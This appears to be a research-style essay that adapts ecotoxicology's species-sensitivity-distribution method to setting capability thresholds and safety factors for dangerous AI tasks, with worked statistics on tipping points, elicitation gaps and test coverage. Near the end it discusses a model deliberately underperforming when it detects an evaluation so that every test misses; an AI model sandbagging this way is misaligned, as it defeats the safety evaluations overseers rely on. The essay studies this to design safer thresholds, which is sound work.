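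The short-term limit is half the Final Acute Value. The underlying tests measure the concentration that severely harms half of the animals, so a limit set at the full value could let a genus at the 5th percentile lose half its members. If a commercially or recreationally important species has a value below the calculated Final Acute Value, toxicologists halve that species' value instead. For long-term exposure, they usually divide the Final Acute Value by the acute-chronic ratio, then check whether effects on plants or the build-up of residues in fish require a lower limit.

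Stephan and colleagues chose 5% by judgement, because other fractions gave limits that "seemed too high or too low" compared with the data. They also warn against treating 5% as the share of species that can acceptably be harmed in the field. The EPA still uses their guidelines for aquatic life.

### The European procedure

The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance on information requirements and chemical safety assessment* (2008) has stricter data requirements for fitting a curve. It calls for long-term NOECs for at least 10 species, and preferably more than 15, from at least eight taxonomic groups. The groups include algae and higher plants, which the US procedure handles separately.

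| | US EPA, 1985 | European Chemicals Agency, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum data | Eight animal families | 10 species in eight groups, including plants |
| Result used for each species | Short-term concentration that severely harms half the animals | Long-term NOEC |
| Curve | Log-triangular, fitted to four genera | Often log-normal, fitted to all species |
| Percentile | 5th | 5th |
| Divide by | 2 | 1 to 5 |
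| If there are too few data | Usually set no limit | Divide the lowest result by a larger factor |

European assessors start from a factor of 5 and must fully justify anything lower. They consider, among other things, the quality of the tests, the variety of species, what is known about how the chemical acts, the uncertainty of the HC5, and any comparison with field results.

Most chemicals do not have enough data for a curve. The assessor then takes the lowest test result and divides it by a factor that depends on what tests are available. For fresh water, the factors are:

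| Available tests | Assessment factor |
|---|---|
| Short-term tests on a fish, an invertebrate and an alga | 1,000 |
| One long-term test, on a fish or the water flea *Daphnia* | 100 |
| Long-term tests on two species at different levels of the food chain | 50 |
| Long-term tests on three species at three levels of the food chain | 10 |

The larger factors allow for four sources of error: variation within and between laboratories, variation within and between species, extrapolation from short-term to long-term effects, and extrapolation from the laboratory to the field. A factor of 1,000 is based on the assumption that all four contribute significantly. Long-term tests remove the need to extrapolate from short-term effects, and tests on more species reduce the uncertainty about the other sources of error.

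An extra test lowers the factor only if it addresses the relevant uncertainty. For example, if algae were the most sensitive group in the short-term tests, one long-term fish test does not lower the factor from 1,000 to 100, because the fish result provides little evidence about the algae.

The factor for seawater can be as high as 10,000. Fifteen phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom, live only in the sea, and none live only in fresh water. The agency assumes that this greater variety of marine animals means a wider spread of sensitivities. It says the data are too limited to establish this and calls the assumption precautionary.

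These rules give companies a reason to test more species. In the ten-species example, the lowest NOEC is 2 µg/L, and dividing it by 10 gives a limit of 0.2 µg/L. The curve gives a limit between 0.36 and 1.8 µg/L, depending on the factor. The European agency requires assessors to calculate the limit both ways and compare the results before choosing.

### Does the curve fit, and how many species are enough?

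The log-normal curve is popular mainly because it is convenient. The European agency calls it "a pragmatic choice" and permits other curves. Hickey and Craig (2012) found no consensus on which curve to use, and noted that formal tests of fit are often ineffective because the data cover so few species.

Newman, Ownby and colleagues (2000), in *Applying Species-Sensitivity Distributions in Ecological Risk Assessment*, checked the assumption of a log-normal distribution on 30 published data sets. Half failed a formal test, and other curves often fitted better. They also estimated how many species a data set needs before adding more barely improves the precision of the HC5. Their estimates ranged from 15 to 55, with a median of 30, which is well above the official minimums.

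They recommended a bootstrap method instead. It draws many new samples from the measured values, takes the 5th percentile of each, and uses the variation between those percentiles to express the uncertainty. This avoids assuming a particular curve, but it can't make up for missing species. With ten species, the 5th percentile lies at or below the value for the most sensitive one, and resampling the same ten values adds no information about what lies below them.

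A curve can fit poorly overall and still give an accurate HC5. Iwasaki and Yanagihara (2025), in *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions*, used chemicals that had been tested on more than 50 species, enough to calculate a reference HC5 directly from the data. They then estimated the HC5 from small samples of those species. Averaging several types of curve did about as well as using a log-normal or log-logistic curve alone. This suggests that having few species is a bigger problem than choosing the wrong standard curve.

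In the ten-species example, the HC5 of 1.8 µg/L is roughly a middle estimate, about as likely to be too high as too low. If a regulator wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of species have NOECs above the limit, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.91 and the limit falls to 0.23 µg/L. That divides the limit by almost eight, more than the largest assessment factor that the European agency normally applies to an HC5. For 30 species with the same mean and spread, the multiplier would be 2.22 and the limit 0.71 µg/L.

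European assessors use the middle estimate in the calculation. They consider the 95% figure when they choose the assessment factor, which is supposed to cover some of the statistical uncertainty.

### Does the limit protect real ecosystems?

Stephan and colleagues describe the ideal test as adding the chemical to many unpolluted lakes and rivers and finding the highest concentration that does no unacceptable harm in any of them. This is not feasible, so researchers compare the HC5 with monitoring results from polluted waters or with results from mesocosms, which are ponds, tanks or artificial streams containing a small ecosystem.

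Lorraine Maltby and colleagues made such a comparison for 16 insecticides in *Insecticide Species Sensitivity Distributions* (2005). They fitted curves to short-term laboratory results for arthropods, the group most sensitive to insecticides, which includes insects and crustaceans. The HC5 with 95% confidence was low enough to prevent harmful effects in the model ecosystems. The middle estimate was generally low enough for a single application but not for repeated or continuous exposure, for which they recommended dividing it by at least five.

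This is fairly good evidence that a low percentile can work if a further margin is added for long exposure. But insecticides are a favourable case, since toxicologists already know which animals the chemicals are designed to kill. A curve that included many fish and algae would have been a less direct guide to the danger.

Monitoring provides weaker evidence. Stephan and colleagues note that most monitoring programmes can detect only declines of more than 20% in the number of species or individuals. A limited field study can show that a limit is too lax, but if it finds no harm, there may still be harm too small for it to detect. They think only high-quality field studies can reliably show that a limit is strict enough.

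Laboratory tests on single species also leave out how species affect each other. A chemical that doesn't harm a fish directly may still starve it by killing the water fleas it eats. Stephan and colleagues expected that important species would usually be safe from this, because their food would be more resistant than they are or the food chain would adapt. De Laender and colleagues (2008) pointed out that researchers had mostly tested the method's practical assumptions and rarely its theoretical ones. Before their study, nobody had tested the assumption that interactions between species leave the distribution unchanged.

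### The tested species are not a random sample

The 5th percentile of the tested species estimates the 5th percentile in nature only if the tested species are representative. The European agency explicitly assumes that the species tested in the laboratory are a random sample from the distribution. In practice, toxicologists test species that survive in laboratories, have standard test methods, or matter to fisheries.

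Forbes and Calow (2002), in *Species Sensitivity Distributions Revisited*, argued that this undermines the method as people use it. They agreed that the true distribution of sensitivities in a community would be a better basis for a limit than existing methods, but the available distributions came from haphazard collections of species and types of effect. When they reweighted the data to match a more realistic balance of plants, plant-eaters and predators, the limit moved unpredictably in both amount and direction. They also found that in some common applications only a few species determine the limit, although supporters claim that the method uses all the data.

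If the two most sensitive species in the ten-species example were its only insects, and nobody had tested insects, the other eight species would give an HC5 of 5.0 µg/L instead of 1.8. The two missing insects have NOECs of 2 and 5 µg/L. The remaining data could fit the curve well, so a test of fit might not reveal the gap. Testing more species of the same kinds would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

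One reply is that regulators choose the species deliberately. Stephan and colleagues include some species that are sensitive to many chemicals, and they prefer tests in water with little of the suspended or organic matter that makes a chemical less toxic. Both choices lower the limit. This is a reasonable defence of the limit as a cautious number, but it means the limit may not protect exactly 95% of species.

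Maltby and colleagues found that, in their insecticide data, the species recommended in official test guidelines had sensitivity distributions that did not differ significantly from those of other species. Habitat and geographical region also made no significant difference, but the mix of taxonomic groups did. Choosing convenient species within the right group may therefore do little harm, but leaving out a sensitive group could do a great deal. This supports the official requirement to cover several groups, and the European advice to fit a separate curve to a sensitive group if a single curve does not fit all the species together.

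Defenders of the curve can also say that dividing the lowest result by a factor is no better, because it relies on the same non-random species and uses only one of them. The European agency counts it as an advantage that the curve uses the whole distribution, and expects assessors to allow for poor coverage of species when they choose the assessment factor. That argument favours the curve when the data are varied enough, but the assessment factor then has to correct for an error that the HC5's confidence interval does not measure.

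The European agency wrote in 2008 that the statistical approach was "still under debate and needs further validation". Del Signore and colleagues (2016), in *Development and application of the SSD approach*, still found open questions about statistical methods and about which effects to measure. Regulators have continued to use the approach. *Water Quality Criteria and Ecological Risk Assessment of Fluoride* (2026) follows a national guideline that recommends it. The paper chooses the curve with the smallest fitting error, then divides the HC5 by an assessment factor.

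## Can the same percentile method be applied to AI tasks?

A higher concentration of a chemical harms more species, and a more capable model can complete more of the tasks that an attacker needs done. A tester could therefore replace species with tasks and set a limit that lies below the level of capability needed for most of them. The parts of the method correspond as follows:

| Ecotoxicology | AI evaluation |
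|---|---|
| Concentration of a chemical | Capability of a model |
| Species | Task that a threat requires |
| LC50, the concentration that kills half the animals of a species | Tipping point, the capability level at which a model has a 50% chance of completing a task |
| HC5, the concentration that exceeds the tolerance of 5% of species | Capability level that exceeds the tipping points of 5% of tasks |
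| Assessment factor | Safety factor |

Individual fish of the same species also differ in what they can survive, much as repeated runs of the same AI task differ in their results.

No developer or regulator appears to have published an AI threshold set at a percentile of tipping points, and recent proposals use other methods. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use expected harm to work out a common limit for cyber misuse, but find the evidence too thin to do the same for biological misuse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deliberately sets low thresholds because reliable risk estimates are missing. The calculation below therefore uses invented numbers for illustration.

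### Where the tipping points come from

Toxicologists find an LC50 by exposing animals to several concentrations. Testers can't vary a model's capability this way, but they can give the same tasks to many models of different capability. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, then places the models and tasks on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this method to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models.

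In the simplest version, each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *d*. The chance that the model completes the task is

*p* = logistic(*θ* − *d*)

Fitting finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the observed passes and failures. When ability *θ* equals difficulty *d*, the chance of passing is 50%, so a task's difficulty is its tipping point. This also holds in a common extension that gives each task its own slope.

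CAISI reports abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of completing a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance.

Only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tied the scale to human working time in *BRIDGE*. They fitted difficulties to the results of many models on several benchmarks, then compared them with the human times for METR's original 170 tasks. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty, and the fitted line explained 81% of the variance. Each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

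This makes it possible to state a tipping point in hours. If a task has a tipping point of 24 hours, a model needs a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours to have an even chance of completing it, though a person might take far more or less time on that task. In the comments on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss said a sizeable share of METR's tasks were as hard for models as typical tasks 22 times longer. Errors in the recorded human times probably explain some of that gap.

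#### How far to trust them

A concentration of 5 µg/L is the same physical quantity for a trout and a water flea, but capability is not a physical quantity. *Position* (2025) points out that ability in item response theory is defined by the chosen statistical model, not by observed accuracy. The simple version also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model.

That assumption is only roughly true. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 250 software security tasks, with four attempts at each task. In every task the agent had to find and repair a vulnerability without being told what it was. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, while Astra completed 17 that Opus never did. With so few attempts, some of these differences are presumably due to chance, but the leading agent also changed from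 one class of vulnerability to another. A model that is unusually good at one kind of attack could therefore pass the tipping point of a dangerous task while its overall ability is still well below that point.

Faults in a task also affect its tipping point. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that estimated difficulty may reflect the task's feasibility and familiarity, the strictness of its scoring, and noise. A task can look hard because its scorer rejects correct answers, or easy because its answer appeared in the training data. The second fault is the greater problem here because a low percentile depends largely on the easiest tasks.

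The small number of models is another weakness. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that developers designed the standard fitting tools for human exams. AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

Testers can't determine the tipping point of a task that no model completes. In CWE-bench, 66 of the 250 tasks had an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, and the number ranged from 48 to 78 when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues refitted the data. For 20 of the tasks, no agent ever succeeded. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their analysis of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the difficulty estimates would have been unreliable.

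Tasks without an exact tipping point can still be included. Charles, Wu and Ducrot (2021), in *How to account for the uncertainty from standard toxicity tests*, fitted species sensitivity distributions in which an uncertain result could be a range instead of a single number. A tester could likewise record a tipping point as "above 32 hours". This loses little information when estimating a low percentile, because the tester needs to know that the task is hard but not exactly how hard.

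Tasks that every model completes are a bigger problem, because their tipping points lie somewhere below the weakest model's ability, and that part of the distribution determines the limit. To locate them, testers would need to run old or small models that sometimes fail these tasks. A developer that tests only its newest models would estimate tipping points precisely for hard tasks but poorly for easy ones.

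### A worked example

Suppose analysts have identified ten tasks that matter for some threat, with tipping points of 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 96 hours. The natural logarithms of these times have a mean of 2.629 and a standard deviation of 1.184. The mean corresponds to a geometric mean of 13.9 hours.

If the tipping points follow a log-normal curve, the 5th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean:

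2.629 − 1.645 × 1.184 = 0.681

Converting back from logarithms gives 2.0 hours. A model with a 50% time horizon of 2.0 hours would have an even chance or better at 5% of such tasks.

This treats the mean and standard deviation of ten tasks as if they were exactly right for all the tasks that matter. A tolerance bound allows for the error. It is a limit that lies beyond a chosen percentile of the whole population with stated confidence. Aldenberg and Jaworska (2000), in *Uncertainty of the Hazardous Concentration and Fraction Affected*, calculated the multipliers for species data, borrowing the mathematics of tolerance limits in industrial quality control. For ten values, the 5th percentile and 95% confidence, the multiplier is 2.911:

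2.629 − 2.911 × 1.184 = −0.818

This gives 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes. Allowing for the small sample of ten tasks divides the limit by about 4.5, before any safety factor for weak prompting or for differences between the test and the real world.

The multiplier depends only on the number of values, so the same table serves for chemicals and tasks. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the bound would change with the number of tasks as follows:

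| Number of tasks | Multiplier | Tolerance bound | 2.0 hours divided by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.203 | 6 minutes | 21 |
| 10 | 2.911 | 26 minutes | 4.5 |
| 30 | 2.220 | 1.0 hours | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.927 | 1.4 hours | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.645 | 2.0 hours | 1 |

Going from five tasks to ten relaxes the limit far more than going from 30 to 100. The allowance also depends on the spread. If the ten tipping points had half the standard deviation, the allowance would be about 2.1 instead of 4.5.

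The true 5th percentile could also be higher than 2.0 hours. Aldenberg and Jaworska's multiplier for the upper bound is 1.017, which gives 4.2 hours. The 90% interval runs from 0.44 to 4.2 hours, nearly a tenfold range.

They also worked out how many species might be affected at a given limit. With ten values, their middle estimate of the 5th percentile (1.8 hours in this example) could, at the 95% confidence limit, lie above 20% of the population instead of 5%. With 30 values, the figure is still 12%. So a developer with ten values who said the middle estimate covered 95% of dangerous tasks might be covering only 80%.

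### A bound without a curve

The tolerance bound of 26 minutes relies on the log-normal curve at a point well below the easiest of the ten tasks, where there are no data to check it. A simpler method needs no curve. A task drawn at random has a 95% chance of lying above the 5th percentile. The chance that all of *n* tasks lie above it is 0.95^*n*. Otherwise at least one task is at or below the percentile, and so the lowest tipping point is a safe bound. The confidence in that bound is

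1 − 0.95^*n*

With ten tasks, the chance that the lowest tipping point falls below the true 5th percentile is only 40%. The lowest tipping point in the example, 2 hours, is therefore more likely than not to be above that percentile. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 tasks.

Nuclear engineers use the same rule for computer simulations of reactors, taking the worst of 59 runs as a bound on the 95th percentile. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that this bound tends to overshoot the percentile substantially and can give overly conservative results. The rule would also be conservative for tasks. If the log-normal curve in the example were exactly right, the lowest of 59 tipping points would typically be a little under an hour, about half the true 5th percentile. In ecotoxicology, *Estimating the 5-percentile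 of the species sensitivity distributions without any assumptions* (van der Hoeven, 2001) uses a similar method, ranking species by sensitivity and reading the HC5 and its confidence limits from the ranks.

A single memorised task among the 59 could also set the limit. Testers could use the second-lowest tipping point instead, but would need 93 tasks for the same confidence.

General suites are easily large enough for either rule, since CWE-bench has 250 tasks and METR's current suite has 228. Finding 59 tasks that are all relevant to one threat is harder. Both the curve and the rule of 59 also require the tasks to be a random sample, and tasks written by a test designer rarely are.

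### Is 5% tolerable?

Setting a limit at the HC5 means accepting that a chemical may affect 5% of species. Aldenberg and Jaworska call this percentage largely arbitrary even for species. But a regulator can at least argue that losing a few species is much less serious than losing most of them.

The argument for a 5th-percentile limit fails when success at a single task is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose there are 1,000 such tasks. Fifty of them have tipping points below the 5th percentile, so a model could stay under the limit and still have at least an even chance of succeeding at any of those fifty.

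A stricter percentile reduces the problem but soon makes the limit too low to be useful. For the ten tasks in the example, the tolerance bound for the 1st percentile is about 7 minutes, which leading models passed long ago. Without fitting a curve to the results, it takes 299 tasks to bound the 1st percentile with 95% confidence. No finite sample can show that there are no dangerous tasks below the limit.

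Defining a tipping point as a 50% chance of success causes a similar problem, because an attacker who can try many times may need only a 10% chance per attempt. For a task with a slope of 1 on Liu and colleagues' scale, a model needs about a sixth as much capability, measured in hours, to reach 10% as to reach 50%. Using the 10% level for every task would lower the 5th percentile from 2.0 hours to 20 minutes.

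### When a threat needs several tasks

Other threats require an attacker to complete several tasks, and for these a low percentile can be much too strict. Irregular notes that an attacker can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities. A model poses the risk if it meets all the minimum requirements of any one combination. For example, a model that can only write spear-phishing messages (fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person) is irrelevant to fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks. A model that also has basic skills in exploiting vulnerabilities and moving between computers on a network poses a very different risk.

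This implies a formula, though Irregular does not state one. A model can complete a pathway if it can do the hardest task on it, so each pathway requires the capability level of its hardest task. The threat becomes possible once a model can complete any one pathway, so the critical level is the lowest of these required levels.

Suppose the ten tasks in the example belong to a threat with two pathways:

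| Pathway | Tipping points of required tasks | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 2 | 12 and 16 hours | 16 hours |

The critical level is 16 hours. The fitted 5th percentile of 2.0 hours is eight times lower, and the tolerance bound is 36 times lower. A developer using either as a threshold would restrict models that are far from completing either pathway.

The percentile also doesn't track changes in how hard the threat is to carry out. The tasks with tipping points of 2 and 4 hours are on neither pathway. Removing them from the suite would raise the 5th percentile to 4.5 hours without making the threat harder to carry out. If analysts instead discovered a third pathway that needed only the 6- and 8-hour tasks, the critical level would halve to 8 hours while the percentile stayed the same.

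The critical level also depends on who uses the model. An attacker who can already do the 24-hour task needs help only with the 8-hour task on the first pathway, so the critical level for that attacker is 8 hours. A model with a 10-hour horizon might be fairly safe in a novice's hands but not in this attacker's.

#### Chance along a pathway

A model at the critical level still fails often. Anterola and colleagues calculate the success rate of a chain of steps by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. They call this an AND-gate because every step must work. An OR-gate needs only one of two routes to work. If the routes succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the overall chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

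If every task in the example has a slope of 1 on Liu and colleagues' scale and success on one task is independent of success on another, a model with a horizon of 16 hours has a 59% chance at the 12-hour task and a 50% chance at the 16-hour task. It therefore completes the second pathway 29% of the time, and would need a horizon of about 29 hours to complete it half the time. The gap between the longest task and the horizon needed is wider for longer chains. Anterola and colleagues mention a test in which an agent attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. A model would have to succeed at each step about 98% of the time to complete a chain of that length half the time.

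But attackers can usually try again after a failure. If the attacker can retry each task once, and the attempts are independent, the chance of completing the second pathway rises from 29% to 62%. If the attacker instead tries each pathway once, the chance that at least one works is 48%. The hardest-task rule is a reasonable rough guide for short pathways, but for long ones it can be too strict or too lax, depending on how easily the attacker can retry.

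#### Pathways that nobody has listed

The critical level of 16 hours also depends on a complete list of pathways. Adding a missed pathway can only lower the level, while adding a missed step to a listed pathway can raise it. Missing a pathway is the dangerous error, and it is hard to rule out because attackers may find one that no analyst considered.

The best argument for keeping a percentile is that analysts may not be able to list the pathways with any confidence, and a limit near the easy end of the relevant tasks allows for pathways they haven't thought of. That limit could still be too high, because an unlisted pathway might need only one task with a tipping point of an hour.

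Pathways would correspond to species more closely than tasks do, because each pathway that opens is a danger in itself. Testers could list many pathways, find the hardest task on each, and study the distribution of those tasks' difficulty. They would still have little reason to choose the 5th percentile, which would leave one pathway in twenty open to models below the limit. Pathways also share tasks, so 59 of them would provide less information than 59 independent ones.

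## What should a safety factor cover, and how large should it be?

The tolerance bound in the worked example allowed for having only ten tasks, but it took the results on those tasks at face value. A model can also score badly because the testers prompted it poorly or stopped it too early. A safety factor may have to allow for:

- error in the measurement itself, from chance and from the choice of tasks
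- the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what the model showed in the test and what better prompting, tools or fine-tuning would bring out
- further training before the next test
- capabilities that no task probed.

Which of these matter depends on what the developer plans to do next. METR's 2024 protocol has an "adjustment" step for this purpose. A developer that plans to train a larger model has to allow for that model's capabilities. One that plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has to allow for any fine-tuning that other people do afterwards.

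Measurement error alone can justify a fairly large safety factor. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 4.2 times the estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was even less certain about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models passed nearly all of the longest tasks in its cyber suite, so the upper error bars were very large.

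### How large is the elicitation gap?

In 2024 the gap looked modest for a model that its developer had already trained well. METR (2024) ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, from about 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

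METR did not consider these numbers conclusive. It had chosen some tasks because a similar agent sometimes passed them, which exaggerates differences between agents. But it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, and full access might have brought out more capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reported the less reassuring finding that some enhancements made after training were worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

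Much of the newer evidence concerns how long testers let a model work. They usually limit this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million, a factor of 7. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, a factor of 6. Both factors could be larger with more tokens, because success on these tasks was still rising at 50 million.

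The gap is much smaller in some other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised the budgets of six models from the usual published level to a much higher one. Success rose by about 12 points on both a set of hard mathematics problems and a set of expert-knowledge questions, but by about 1 point or less on two software engineering benchmarks and a medical one.

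But the software engineering budgets were already large, at about 7 and 16 million tokens. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering by about 25%. The elicitation gap therefore depends on how much effort testers have already made, and a safety factor that suits one team's tests may be far too small for another's.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On the expert-knowledge questions, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points without it. An attacker testing an exploit usually gets such feedback. AISI suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

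A model's score can also depend on its scaffold, the program that lets the model use tools and returns their results to it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general-assistant questions with three scaffolds. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds if we exclude runs affected by a software fault, and by 14 if we count those runs as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

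On its own software tasks, however, METR (2026) found no significant difference in the time horizon of Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 between its general scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, from 8 to 32 million, barely changed the result either. So a factor of 7 seems justified for a cyber test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, but it would probably be excessive for METR's software tasks.

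A small budget can be enough to exploit the gap. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that a hacking agent's performance could improve by more than 40% for under $36 of compute. A developer can also look for the gap directly. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The model's scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 overall, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold.

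The original model scored zero on one of these tests because it refused, so multiplying its score by a safety factor of any size still gives zero.

### Percentages need a different kind of margin

Multiplying by a safety factor makes sense for hours and compute, which have a natural zero and no upper limit. It makes less sense for a success rate, because the result can exceed 100%, as it does when 60% is doubled. Adding a fixed number of percentage points can also push a high rate past 100%, and the same addition can be a very different relative increase depending on the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 11% makes success eleven times as frequent, while a rise from 50% to 60% makes it only 1.2 times as frequent.

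Testers can avoid impossible percentages by applying the margin to the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. Multiplying the odds by a factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds, and the result always converts back to a rate below 100%.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The odds go from 0.053 to 0.429, so the factor is 8.1 and the shift in log-odds is 2.1. The same shift has these effects at other starting points:

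| Measured success rate | Rate after a shift of 2.1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% |

OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 also multiplied the odds by about 8, and METR's later work multiplied them by 1.4. In an experiment Starace cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with more, a 3.3-fold increase in the odds.

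A shift in log-odds also changes the time horizon by a factor. On the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a shift of 2.1 changes it by a factor of about 13. As with the choice of success rate, the factor depends on the slope of the model's curve, so the same log-odds margin gives different margins in hours for different models.

A success rate of 0% has no finite log-odds, so testers can start from an upper confidence limit instead. If a model fails all 30 independent runs at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 9.5%. Raising the log-odds of that limit by 2.1 gives a success rate of 46%. So 30 straight failures with a small token budget are weak evidence that the model would also fail with a large one.

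The result also depends on whether testers shift the average or each task. In the invented suite of six security tasks, shifting the average of 53% gives 90%. Shifting each task separately gives 64%, because the two tasks that the model always failed stay at 0%. The lower figure assumes that no amount of elicitation would let the model solve those tasks, which is hard to defend when AISI solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after raising the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. Shifting the average has the opposite problem, because it treats tasks that the model cannot do as merely difficult. Rerunning the two failed tasks with a much larger budget would be better than choosing between these assumptions.

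### A margin from the coverage of the tests

An elicitation experiment improves results only on the tasks in the suite and gives no information about the gaps between them. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) provides a model that testers can use to derive a margin for those gaps.

Suppose dangers lie on a single scale from mild to severe. A model's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects. This estimate can be below the true level but not above it, because the model fails every test above that level. The size of the gap depends on the test sensitivity *r*, the rate at which tests detect a capability per unit of the scale.

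The estimate falls short by more than *m* only if all the tests in the stretch of length *m* just below the true level miss. Divide that stretch into small pieces of width *d*. If *r* is constant, the tests in each piece detect the capability with probability *rd*, so they all miss with probability (1 − *rd*)^(*m*/*d*). As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

chance of falling short by more than *m* = e^(−*rm*)

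If *r* varies, the area under its curve over that stretch replaces *rm*.

Setting the chance to 5% gives *m* = 3.0/*r*, so with *r* = 2 per level, the margin is 1.5 levels. In METR's 2024 protocol, each level covers tasks four times as long as the last, so 1.5 levels is a factor of 4^1.5, or 8. To catch a model with an 8-hour capability 95% of the time, testers would have to act on any detection at one hour or above. The average shortfall is about 1/*r*, which here is half a level, or a factor of 2.

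An *r* of 2 requires several tests at every level. Suppose each test independently has a 50% chance of detecting a capability that the model has, and the tests are evenly spread:

| Tests per level | *r* | 95% margin | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.3 levels | 400 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2.2 levels | 20 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 1.4 levels | 7 |
| 6 | 4.16 | 0.7 levels | 2.7 |

METR's protocol had only one or two tasks at its top two levels, where this calculation would give a factor between 20 and 400. Writing a few more hard tasks would reduce the factor more than any refinement of the statistics.

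Tests must also cover levels above the threshold. Bova and colleagues simulate a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. When tests are spread evenly across the scale, the less sensitive of their two suites has a slightly under 10% chance of still not having detected that a model crossed the threshold when its true level reaches 10. If testing almost stops above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. Gekker and colleagues similarly advise testing at the critical level and within a certain margin of it.

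#### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that dangers lie on one scale, that tests never give false positives, and that failing a harder test reveals nothing about easier ones. Bova and colleagues write that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also found it hard to infer *r* from published evaluations, so *r* = 2 is illustrative rather than measured.

False positives make the estimate too high, and a single memorised task can determine it, which is partly why METR averaged instead. But the factor of 8 does not carry over to an average. Multiplying the 2.8-hour horizon in METR's Example 4 by 8 gives 22 hours, far shorter than the month-long tasks the model sometimes completed.

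It is more dangerous when all the tests miss for the same reason. Bova and colleagues mention that a model might deliberately underperform when it detects an evaluation. If there is a 2% chance that this makes every test miss, the 95% margin for *r* = 2 rises from 1.5 levels to 1.7, and the factor rises from 8 to 11. If the chance is 10%, no margin gives 95% confidence, because the estimate is useless at least 10% of the time. A faulty scaffold or a policy of refusing could also make every test miss.

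The margin also does not cover a capability on a separate scale. A suite of computer tasks has zero sensitivity to persuasive ability, and the margin grows without limit as *r* approaches zero, so covering that ability requires a new test rather than a larger factor.

### Combining several factors

Suppose a developer assigns a factor of 3 to each of the four sources of error listed at the start. This is realistic for at least one of them, since if METR's error for Opus 4.5 is roughly log-normal, its 95th percentile is about 3.4 times the estimate.

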